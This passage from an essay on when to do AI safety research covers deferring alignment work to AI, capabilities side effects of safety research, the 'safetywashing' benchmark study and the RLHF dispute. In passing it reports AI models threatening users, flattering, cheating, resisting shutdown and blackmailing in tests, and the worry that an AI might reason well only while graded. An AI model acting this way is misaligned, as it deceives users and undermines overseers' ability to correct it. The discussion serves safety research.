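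Soares thinks that observing how current models behave can largely be done in parallel, while working out the right concepts for understanding minds mostly has to happen one step after another. It is hard to imagine a committee producing general relativity in a few months. He also thinks fields often build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation replaces them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, a few years of intense effort near the end won't be enough, however many brilliant people take part.

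He also doesn't think that alignment researchers "stack," in the sense that four times as many would finish in about a quarter of the time. Talented newcomers tend to pursue new directions of their own.

One reader objected that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering can move much faster when more people join, as it does in wartime. Another replied that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem. Soares's 25 years is much longer than Ord's couple of years, and neither figure comes from a study of alignment research. Researchers may also need many parallel experiments to find out which theoretical questions deserve years of thought.

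Suppose people do 1 unit of safety research a year for two years. With help from AI, they then do 10 units a year for half a year, until the point of no return. The early work makes up 2 of the 7 units completed, or 29 percent. That share depends on how long the AI-assisted period lasts and how good the work is.

| AI-assisted period | Useful units from that period | Early work as a share of the total |
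|---|---|---|
| Half a year at 10 units a year | 5 | 29% |
| The same, but half the work is worthless | 2.5 | 44% |
| Half a year at 50 units a year | 25 | 7% |
| Two years at 10 units a year | 20 | 9% |

If the units of labor are interchangeable, waiting looks tolerable in most of these cases. But if the work includes four steps that must be done in order, each taking at least six months, people who start immediately can finish in two years, with six months to spare. People who wait for AI until the last six months can complete only one of the four steps, even though 71 percent of all the labor is available in that period.

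AI might also shorten the steps. If it cut each one to six weeks, all four would fit into the last half-year. So it matters a great deal whether AI makes each step faster or only adds researchers.

Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, make and test improvements in turn. He expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share results immediately. But a training run includes computations that must wait for earlier ones, and copies of one model tend to think alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

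He is writing about research that makes AI more capable, so these limits could delay dangerous AI as well as the work to make it safe. They are a reason to start safety work early only if it has more steps left that must be done in sequence than capabilities research does. Soares presumably thinks it does, because he expects dangerous AI to arrive before anyone has worked out the concepts needed to control it. Someone who thinks alignment is mostly a matter of careful engineering has less reason to hurry.

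### Handing the research over to AI

The most ambitious form of deferral is the hand-off, in which AI systems take over safety research from people. In 2022 Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed that researchers aim for a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. He meant an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI.

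He argued that a complete solution might be beyond human ability, so people should first build an AI that can help them find one. The AI wouldn't have to be smarter than the best experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once. It wouldn't need to have access to the open internet or reveal everything it knew, as long as it was sometimes helpful. People find it easier to judge an idea than to invent one, so they could choose the best of a hundred or even a million suggestions.

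OpenAI adopted the plan in 2023. It formed a team to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, as Leike discussed in the AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI dissolved the team the following year, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

By January 2026 Leike thought the automated researcher was "in sight." In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that Claude was producing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts from its experiments. In an informal poll, managers in alignment said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. But his team had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks," whose answers nobody can reliably score, despite working on them for much of 2025. Choosing a promising research direction is one such task. Leike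 suggested that models could make up for poor taste by trying many things and then repeating the most interesting experiments.

AI does better where researchers can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Public benchmarks already existed for these failures, but not for the fuzzy problems that worry Leike. The best methods reduced all the targeted failures significantly while largely preserving the models' general capabilities, but the researchers wrote that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up progress towards aligned AI.

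### Research that only looks good

Wentworth thinks the hand-off is likely to fail because people won't recognize bad research. He calls this "slop," work that seems fine at first glance but isn't. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he compares the plan to a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The expert can't make the client understand why this is impossible. A client who knows that little can't ask sensible questions and won't notice that the project has failed, so he can't fix it by trial and error.

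Leike gives the usual reply, that checking is easier than inventing. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay added that if this were false, even a person who solved alignment would have trouble convincing anyone. But how much easier checking is also matters. Suppose 5 percent of an AI's proposals are sound, and human reviewers accept 90 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the flawed ones. Out of 100 proposals, they accept about 4.5 sound ones and 19 flawed ones, so only 19 percent of what they accept is sound. Asking for a million proposals would not change that percentage. If the reviewers learned to accept only 2 percent of the flawed proposals, 70 percent of what they accepted would be sound.

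Wentworth's objection is therefore also an argument for doing alignment research now, since people learn to judge such research largely by doing it. He thinks even incomplete expertise would help. Another researcher who commented on Leike's proposal was much more hopeful about the hand-off, but similarly concluded that if alignment is the most important job to automate, working hard on it is a good way to prepare for automating it.

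Greenblatt and Wentworth argued about whether people need to check the research at all. Greenblatt guessed that careful work with current methods could bring the risk from handing over to superintelligence down to perhaps 25 percent. His guess doesn't assume that humans can evaluate every result. They might instead examine the AI systems' honesty and judgment on other matters, much as a patient chooses a surgeon without being able to assess the surgery. He asked whether Wentworth would also expect disaster if people handed the work to aliens, or to another group of humans. Wentworth said that handing it to aliens would be fatal, and that with humans the outcome would depend on the details.

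Wentworth thinks people can safely hand the safety problem to an AI only if they can tell slop from good work and make sure that the AI's more powerful successors stay aligned too. He considers these the core of the problem, so people would have to do the hardest part before they could safely hand it over. If he is right, an early hand-off saves little work and could well be fatal, because a company would go on to build superintelligence with a method that only looked sound.

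One difficulty for his story is that an AI that produces slop about alignment might also produce slop about improving itself, in which case its successors wouldn't be very powerful. But developers can catch slop about capabilities much more easily, since they can measure whether a new training method works.

Josh Clymer tried to answer the slop objection in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). Developers would reward an AI for reasoning well, for example by updating properly on evidence and pointing out important uncertainties, rather than for reaching conclusions that graders already hold. They would use questions on which the graders have no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrollment. They could then train a model without recent data and see whether it rediscovers research from the missing years.

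Clymer acknowledged that this fails if the AI is seriously misaligned from the beginning, since it might reason well only while people can grade its work. Critics in the comments thought an AI could often distinguish original research from questions people can grade. To keep it from telling them apart, developers might have to withhold so much knowledge that it would do research poorly. Another critic found AI hard to use for mathematics because its output looked so convincing that finding the mistakes took longer than doing the work from scratch.

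AI can also speed up research without taking it over. One commenter thought that cheap, fast systems able to do week-long machine learning tasks could make safety work five to ten times faster, even if they never produced an interesting idea. Even if AI did such tasks instantly, they would have to make up 80 percent of the work for a fivefold speed-up and 90 percent for a tenfold one. A critic doubted that reaching a deep understanding of intelligence consists mostly of such tasks.

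The mistakes may also be correlated. Human scientists catch errors partly because different groups make different ones and criticize each other. A reader of Leike's post argued that if one model, or several closely related ones, did most of the research, the whole field could share the same blind spots. Having the model repeat an experiment many times, as Leike suggests, would catch random errors but not those caused by shared blind spots.

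Transformer reports that Greenblatt has also put the existential risk from misalignment at 7 percent in a world with the political will for international coordination and heavy spending on safety. This isn't directly comparable with his 25 percent for the hand-off, but it suggests that he thinks the outcome depends a great deal on how hard people try, which is a reason not to wait.

### Whether there will be time at the end

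Leaving safety work for later succeeds only if there is a period when AI can do excellent safety research but isn't yet dangerous. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, doubts there will be one. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues that safety won't solve itself over time and that an "AI scientist" won't solve it either.

Barak accepts that businesses will want safer AI as they use it for more important things. Airlines had the same incentive, and fatal accidents now occur on about one in 16 million flights. But it took 50 years to reduce deaths per passenger-kilometer about a hundredfold, and he doesn't think AI developers have that long. In March 2026 he wrote on the blog Windows on Theory that models had become better aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

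Barak has two objections to relying on an AI scientist. First, abilities improve unevenly and many companies compete, so by the time AI is a superhuman safety researcher, people will already be using it widely in places where it could do great harm. Second, he expects safety to come from many overlapping protections rather than one brilliant idea, and people have to build those protections in advance. For example, an AI that finds software flaws is of limited use if the affected devices have no secure way to receive updates. Even known fixes spread slowly. Researchers found weaknesses in MD5, a method for verifying data, in 1996, but many systems still used it in 2020. Barak would therefore always devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to safety, instead of planning to use AI for safety first and everything else later.

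Cotton-Barratt has also considered when safety will be hardest. People sometimes describe alignment as a problem to solve once, and sometimes describe a "safety tax," the resources continually needed to keep AI safe. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) combines these ideas by letting the tax change as the technology becomes more powerful. In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), he guesses that the tax is low for AI about as smart as people, which would struggle to take over, and highest for mild to moderate superintelligence. He guesses that it then falls because people and AI systems will have worked out much of the theory by that stage.

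On this picture, much of the hardest work comes later, when AI can help. But the middle period is when automated capabilities research is most likely to outpace automated safety research, because capabilities are easier to measure and safety may require philosophical judgment that AI systems acquire late. One reader gave only a 30 to 40 percent chance that even a superintelligence would be philosophically competent unless its developers worked hard to make it so. Cotton-Barratt replied that safety needs only a weaker skill, reasoning well about factual questions that nobody can yet test. He wants people to prepare politically for the expensive period and to continue safety work for early human-level AI, since nobody can do that work later.

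Some people have argued for reaching powerful AI quickly so that researchers have something realistic to study. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, on their book's website, that this argument made somewhat more sense in 2015 than it does now. Nobody fully understands why Microsoft's Sydney threatened users, or why later models flattered people, cheated or resisted shutdown in tests. Yudkowsky and Soares think existing models already show enough unexplained behavior to occupy researchers for decades. They also see the current approach to building AI as a dead end for alignment, so newer models of the same kind would be of limited help.

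Their reply to the claim that researchers have too little to study is convincing. Researchers still can't use today's models to answer some questions, such as how a system behaves once it understands its situation better than its testers do. But there is no need to hurry to build such a system while simpler failures remain unexplained.

### AI-led research in 2026

Expecting AI to do much of the research has become far less speculative. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude's judgment also seems to have improved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's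 score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026.

These figures help the case for deferral, but Anthropic based the 26 percent on ratings by its own models. The figure also covers all AI research and development, so it doesn't show how much safety research Claude can lead. And if AI speeds up capabilities and safety work equally, safety researchers get more done each month but have less time overall.

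In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's earlier attempt to assess this kind of acceleration, arguing that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence and that Anthropic had overlooked a possible large speed-up before full automation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This mainly supports starting safety work now. A safety project that once had two years before models reached a certain level now has about one, and the measured gains are on tasks where success is easy to check.

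The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts that month. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its contributors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

A forecast this short supports both sides of the argument. It removes most of the nearsightedness Ord describes, because researchers can now study systems that are probably close relatives of the dangerous ones. But it also reduces what unaided humans can still contribute. If the first period in the illustrative case lasts one year instead of two, early work falls from 29 to 17 percent of the total. Only three of the four six-month steps can be finished in a year and a half, even by people who start today. Long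 theoretical projects are then worth starting only if AI can shorten them or the forecast is wrong, which it may well be.

The other way to fit in the fourth step is to lengthen the period. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development so that alignment research could keep up. The company was least certain whether alignment could be solved if AI began to improve itself without human help, because rare faults might then compound from one generation to the next. A pause would provide serial time, which adding researchers cannot do, but companies would need a way to verify that their rivals had stopped too.

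## How safety research makes AI more capable

Soares criticized alignment researchers whose work brings AI closer, because it leaves less time for slow theoretical research. Researchers can speed up AI without meaning to when their safety work also makes AI more capable, a side effect called a capabilities externality.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, explain capabilities externalities by comparing three models. Suppose a researcher wants to beat model A's score on a safety test. She might build model B, which scores higher but is no more capable in other ways, or model C, which scores higher and is also better at most other things. Model C's extra ability is the externality. They use "general capabilities" to mean such things as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems, so a model that gets better only at spotting requests for bomb-making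 instructions hasn't become more capable in this sense.

### Five ways it happens

Sometimes a safety method makes models more useful, and RLHF is the standard example. People preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. The small model almost certainly knew less, but it was much better at doing what they asked.

Researchers who learn how a model works inside may also show engineers how to improve it. For example, software that displays what is happening during training helps engineers spot problems early and waste less time on failed runs. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* suggests that most interpretability research helps them less, since engineers can usually try a change faster than current tools could explain it. A bigger worry is that an interpretability team might publish a result that points to a better kind of model, and the rest of the field would rush to exploit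 it. MIRI kept some of its theoretical research secret partly because it thought the work might advance capabilities. But a few years ago one safety researcher could not name any leading model that owed its accuracy to interpretability, so this was mainly a future danger.

Better evaluation can provide a better training signal. Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI when people can't easily judge its work. In one such project, OpenAI trained models to criticize ChatGPT's answers, and the models found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless. A developer can use critics like these to catch misbehavior, clean up training data, and train a more capable model.

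A prompting technique can become a training method. People first got language models to reason step by step by asking them to, and developers later trained models to do it without being asked. Something similar could happen with a safety technique in which a developer scripts an AI agent to think through the consequences of each action before taking it. The agent can be scripted to check whether an action will work as well as whether it is ethical, and a developer could then train the agent on the actions that passed. According to one researcher who proposed the technique, several people have invented it independently, often with alignment in mind. This is only weak evidence that safety research sped up progress on AI agents, since people who wanted better agents also had good reason to try the technique.

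Finally, a safer product can attract investment. One critic of Hendrycks's views pointed out that confident false statements were a major obstacle to deploying language models at companies such as Google. A method that made models more honest would help remove that obstacle even if it didn't make them more intelligent. Revenue from deployment could then pay for larger models, and competitors would respond. One reader of *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* considered such indirect effects more immediate than direct help to engineers.

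Others reply that safety research has a far smaller commercial effect than direct work on capabilities. They add that the same argument would count against even warning people about AI, since warnings also draw attention and money to it. Nobody seems to have measured the commercial effect of safety research, and it probably varies a lot between methods.

### Why the line is hard to draw

People usually intend an AI to do a task well, so aligning it with their intentions overlaps with making it more capable. When a user asks for a program and gets one that doesn't work, the failure is one of alignment if the model could have written a working program, and one of capability if it couldn't. The user sees the same broken program either way, and training that rewards working programs could fix either problem.

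Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that people prefer smarter models, so training a model on their preferences about summaries or code can amount to making it more intelligent. They would rather have researchers teach models about lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, and about moral considerations. A model would learn much less from this about how to do ordinary tasks.

Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model has correct beliefs. A well-calibrated model has the right amount of confidence, so that about 70 percent of the claims it is 70 percent sure of are true. An honest model reports what it believes. If a model is 70 percent sure a drug is safe but tells a patient that it is certainly safe, the model is being dishonest, even if the drug turns out to be safe. Teaching the model more pharmacology would improve its accuracy,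 which is a general capability. Teaching it to report its actual confidence would make it more honest without teaching it anything about drugs. They therefore advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers another way to separate safety research from capabilities research. It argues that mainstream AI research tries to improve average performance, while alignment research has to limit how bad the worst outcomes can be. If a model handles a million requests a day and succeeds on 99.9 percent of them, it still fails 1,000 times a day. Whether those failures are clumsy sentences or instructions for making a nerve agent matters far more than the success rate.

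Safety and capability can also compete for the same resources. A neural network can store more concepts than it has neurons by letting their patterns of activity overlap, which researchers call superposition. This improves average performance, but the overlapping concepts interfere with each other, and an attacker can exploit the interference. *The special case fallacy* uses this example to argue that even if safety is one kind of capability, general capabilities research won't necessarily achieve it.

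Some people doubt that researchers can sort their work into these categories. One argument is that alignment and capabilities are properties of AI systems, and that nobody can reliably predict which of them a discovery will improve. Darwin studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles that apply to all living things, and a general insight into neural networks would probably also have many uses. People who disagree about how hard alignment is will also disagree about which of those uses are good. On this view, researchers should favor work on worst-case behavior and on understanding how models think, while accepting that it may also affect capabilities.

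### A rule against side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that safety researchers improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. They add that, to be more cautious, researchers should avoid advancing general capabilities at all, even as a side effect.

Their main reason is that intelligence can make an AI either safer or more dangerous. A more capable model makes fewer accidental mistakes, but it can do more harm if somebody misuses it or it has the wrong goals. Research that improves both a safety score and general capabilities may not reduce the total risk. They also want safety research to produce progress that wouldn't have happened anyway, and many people already work on capabilities.

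Much of ordinary AI development also helps safety. Pretraining, the initial training on a large body of data, makes models both more accurate and more robust. An AI that understands the world better can do more and is less likely to cause harm it didn't foresee. Work on safety goals such as truthfulness and learning what users prefer can also advance capabilities.

Anomaly detection shows how a researcher can improve safety without making AI much more capable. An anomaly detector warns people when a model receives input unlike its training data. More accurate image-recognition models also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher could improve detection just by building a more accurate model. But some methods improve detection without raising accuracy much. These methods are also necessary, because if the trend between accuracy and detection continued, even a model with perfect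 accuracy would score only about 88 percent on the measure of detection.

Researchers who want to follow the rule have to test whether their method advances the safety goal and whether it also raises a standard measure of general capabilities, such as image recognition accuracy or Atari game scores.

Some researchers say they need more capable models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that other people will build those models anyway, and that there are enough neglected safety problems to work on in the meantime. Some companies say they must stay ahead of their rivals because they have the best intentions. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that a company can count on keeping a large lead, and think it might reduce risk more by spending the resources it uses to compete on safety instead.

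Their rule works best when a method directly makes a model more useful, because comparing scores before and after would reveal the improvement. The same comparison would not show that an interpretability result will inspire a better kind of model three years later, or that a safer product will bring in investors. The strict version could also rule out methods whose benefits are much larger than their side effects. *Safety and General Capabilities*, from an AI safety textbook, offers a milder version, in which researchers should pay attention to these side effects and try to speed up safety more than capabilities.

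### Which safety tests track capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika later joined a larger team that checked whether popular safety tests measure anything separate from general capabilities. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the scores on the same scale.
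2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model. They called the result the capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

In symbols, the capabilities score of model *i* is:

Cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here z is the model's rescaled result on each test and w is that test's weight. This single number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results, because a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

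A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low. They scored every safety test so that a higher result meant a safer model.

| What the test rewards | Test | Correlation with capabilities |
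|---|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Good conversation, as judged by an AI | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | Three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
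| Behaving ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

About half of the tests closely tracked capabilities. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a higher score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA and present it as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing." Tests of moral knowledge tracked capabilities, but tests of how models behave often did not. More capable models were better at recognizing the right thing to do but more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

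Small differences in a test's design could reverse its correlation with capabilities. BBQ, a test of social bias, has some questions that give enough information to answer and others that are ambiguous. The correlation was 0.77 for the questions with enough information and −0.37 for the ambiguous ones.

Calibration also depended on the measure. The Brier score, for which lower is better, averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and what turned out to be true. In the simplest case, it has two parts:

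Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is always 60 percent confident and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is always 99 percent confident but is right 90 percent of the time is overconfident, yet it has a better Brier score, about 0.10, because it is more accurate. In the chat models, results on the Brier score had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that uses only the gap between confidence and accuracy.

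Ren and colleagues recommended that everyone who designs a safety test report its correlation with capabilities. They concluded that researchers should use these measurements, rather than abstract arguments, to judge what is separate from capabilities. They also called alignment theory a counterproductive guide for machine learning research.

A high correlation between capabilities and a safety test score shows that more capable models do better on the test, but not that improving the score makes models more capable. A larger model might do better on ETHICS, for example, while training a model on moral questions might not improve its mathematics. To find out whether a safety method makes a model more capable, researchers have to compare the same model with and without the method.

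A high correlation might also mean that a real safety problem is shrinking as models improve, which would be a reason to work on something else. Some of the tests were never meant to measure safety. For example, the science questions in GPQA, which had a correlation of 0.78, were written to be hard enough for experiments on supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors.

### What later measurements found

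The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, but newer work supports its main finding. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and analyzed the 48 tests that gave usable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related to capability tests than to other tests of the same safety property. For privacy and unsafe behavior the relation was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The findings held for models from both before and after October 2024.

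One question in BBQ says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

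Tests of refusing harmful requests were an exception. Models that did well on them tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which penalize a model for turning down harmless requests. Test format also mattered. Tests in which an AI judged free-form answers resembled each other more than tests that supposedly measured the same thing.

For AI agents, which act through software tools, the relation between capability and safety depends on the kind of safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured their general knowledge. Knowledge correlated at 0.60 with completing customer-service tasks, but only at 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When the researchers expanded the last comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, so the apparent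 danger of more knowledgeable models may have been partly due to the initial choice of models.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on who developed them. This suggests that safety depends on developers' choices as well as on capabilities, although general knowledge is an incomplete measure of what an agent can do. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general improvements alone would predict.

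*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed about 3 percent of a model's parameters, chosen because they seemed critical for safety. The model became much less safe but hardly less useful. At least some safety behavior is therefore separate enough from usefulness that researchers could probably work on it without making models much more capable. The same review found that some safety properties improve as models grow, others get worse, and many show no clear trend.

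But a low correlation with capabilities doesn't prove that a test measures safety well. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81 percent covered only known, predefined risks. A method could do well on such a test, have no effect on capabilities and still do little against unforeseen dangers.

### The case for welcoming the overlap

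Some people think safety research should make AI more capable where it can. They start from the "alignment tax," the extra resources needed to build an aligned AI rather than an equally capable unaligned one. If the tax is high, developers are tempted to skip the safety work. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, from AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research program, argues that the tax could fall below zero. The methods that align an AI would then also make it more capable, so even developers who don't care about safety would want to use them.

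AE Studio expects companies to keep building more capable AI because they have so much to gain from it. It argues that safety methods that help companies compete will spread, while those that slow them down will lose out. Ideally, researchers would find a technique that removed the risk of extinction and improved capabilities so much that nobody could compete without it.

The best existing example is again RLHF. It made models less toxic, and every leading company adopted it because it made the models better products. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2022 that this training made large models more capable but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax* also cites OpenAI's o1, which was better than earlier models at solving multi-step problems and resisting jailbreaks. It attributes both improvements to rewarding each step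 of the model's reasoning, but OpenAI gave few details of o1's training, so that explanation is partly a guess.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that people can't make good use of AI they can't control, so unsolved alignment problems may hold back capabilities. That helps explain why companies might pay for alignment research. It also means that alignment researchers who solve these problems would remove one of the few natural brakes on AI development.

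Critics in the comments argued that AE Studio was making the wrong comparison. Suppose training a model to be both helpful and harmless raises its usefulness from 70 to 80, so the tax looks like −10. If training it only to be helpful would have raised its usefulness to 82, then adding harmlessness still reduced usefulness by 2 points. A company that cared only about usefulness would train only for helpfulness. AE Studio replied that the two benefits might be inseparable in some techniques.

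Another critic objected that "alignment tax" can mean different things, such as how much safety work reduces an AI's usefulness on average, or how much harder it is to build the first safe AI powerful enough to transform the world than the first dangerous one. Safety work could make AI more useful on average even if the dangerous AI remained much easier to build. AE Studio accepted this. Its examples therefore show that developers will willingly adopt some safety methods, but not that those methods will be enough for more powerful AI.

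In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 17 percent of the AI experts surveyed agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But people who work on capabilities might welcome safety research because it can make AI more capable, which is what worries Soares.

### What alignment researchers think

AE Studio developed its argument after surveying about 125 alignment researchers in early 2024. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that about 70 percent somewhat or strongly disagreed with avoiding alignment research that has "some probability of also advancing capabilities." About 65 percent disagreed that alignment research and advancing capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be much more hostile to capabilities work.

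According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which covers the same survey, more than 60 percent of these respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents thought capabilities were advancing so fast that alignment research would add little. The survey didn't ask for reasons, so this is only one possible explanation.

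AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, so the sample was not random. It offered to donate $40 to charity for each participant who currently had a grant for alignment research. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40 percent had been in the field for two years or more. AE Studio later described the sample as more than 100 grant-funded researchers, but its list of donations accounts for only 93 people. The difference may be because it stopped donating for responses after March 9.

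The survey's wording is a bigger problem than its sample. Almost any useful research has some probability of advancing capabilities, so a person could reject the statement and still oppose publishing a method that was likely to make models much more powerful. The survey also predates most of the rapid progress of the past two years. At the time, most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people in all areas) within five years. Someone who now expects it much sooner might be less willing to accept research that brings it closer, or might think that alignment researchers can no longer do much to change how soon it arrives.

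## The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF is the best-documented case of safety research that made AI more commercially valuable. Researchers who worried about misaligned AI developed it from 2017 onwards, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 drew a great deal of money and attention to AI. Christiano, who led much of the early work, thinks it did more good than harm. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks it did a lot to speed up the race to build powerful AI. They debated this publicly in early 2023 and put numbers on their disagreement.

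### From backflips to ChatGPT

It is easy to see whether a robot has cleaned a table but hard to write a formula that rewards it for doing so. If the formula is slightly wrong, the robot learns to score well without doing what its owner wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) connected this difficulty to the fear that advanced AI would pursue the wrong goals, and suggested letting people judge the behavior directly.

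The team from OpenAI and DeepMind showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors chose the better clip, usually within five seconds. On the robot tasks, 700 choices took less than an hour of human time. The system learned most of the tasks even though people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what it did. With about an hour of feedback, it also learned new behaviors, such as a backflip, that nobody had a good formula for scoring.

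Christiano and colleagues listed ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings, published between 2011 and 2016, and said their basic approach was the same as one from 2012. Their contribution was to make that approach work with deep learning on much harder tasks.

Getting the method to work on language took longer. A prototype in mid-2017 was not promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team at OpenAI, which finished its first language project in 2019. After the 2020 work on summaries, some of the team began applying the method to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT.

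Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. They still preferred it 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They also preferred it about 73 percent of the time to a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate answers written by people. The reinforcement learning used less than 2 percent as much computation as GPT-3's original training.

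Ouyang and colleagues gave several safety reasons for the work. Using RLHF on real products showed them what worked, and several proposals for aligning superhuman AI use it as a building block. Because RLHF cost little and did little damage to the model's other abilities, companies would be less tempted to leave their models unaligned. They also concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, RLHF made a model more useful than a 100-fold increase in size did. They presented this as a reason to invest in alignment, but the finding would appeal just as much to a company that cared only about sales.

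InstructGPT was more obedient than GPT-3, which sometimes made it less safe. It produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to. Ouyang and colleagues thought the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they followed harmful instructions.

OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small changes in how it collected the data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked the model's replies. Anyone could use ChatGPT for free. OpenAI's staff did not expect much from it. Liam Fedus, a scientist there, said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that the company hadn't wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance." Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

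### Christiano's defense

That month, Christiano (2023) explained in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* why he still stood behind the work. He thinks the simplest plausible strategy for alignment is for people, perhaps with help from AI, to judge a model's actions by their likely consequences and train it to take actions they rate highly. He always expected the basic version to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it.

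He was mainly interested in remedies, such as having AI systems help the human judges or debate each other in front of them. But these remedies also require a model to learn from expensive human judgments, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that was impractical, so somebody had to get basic RLHF working first. He also thought that few people would care about a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody had built it and models were still failing in much more ordinary ways.

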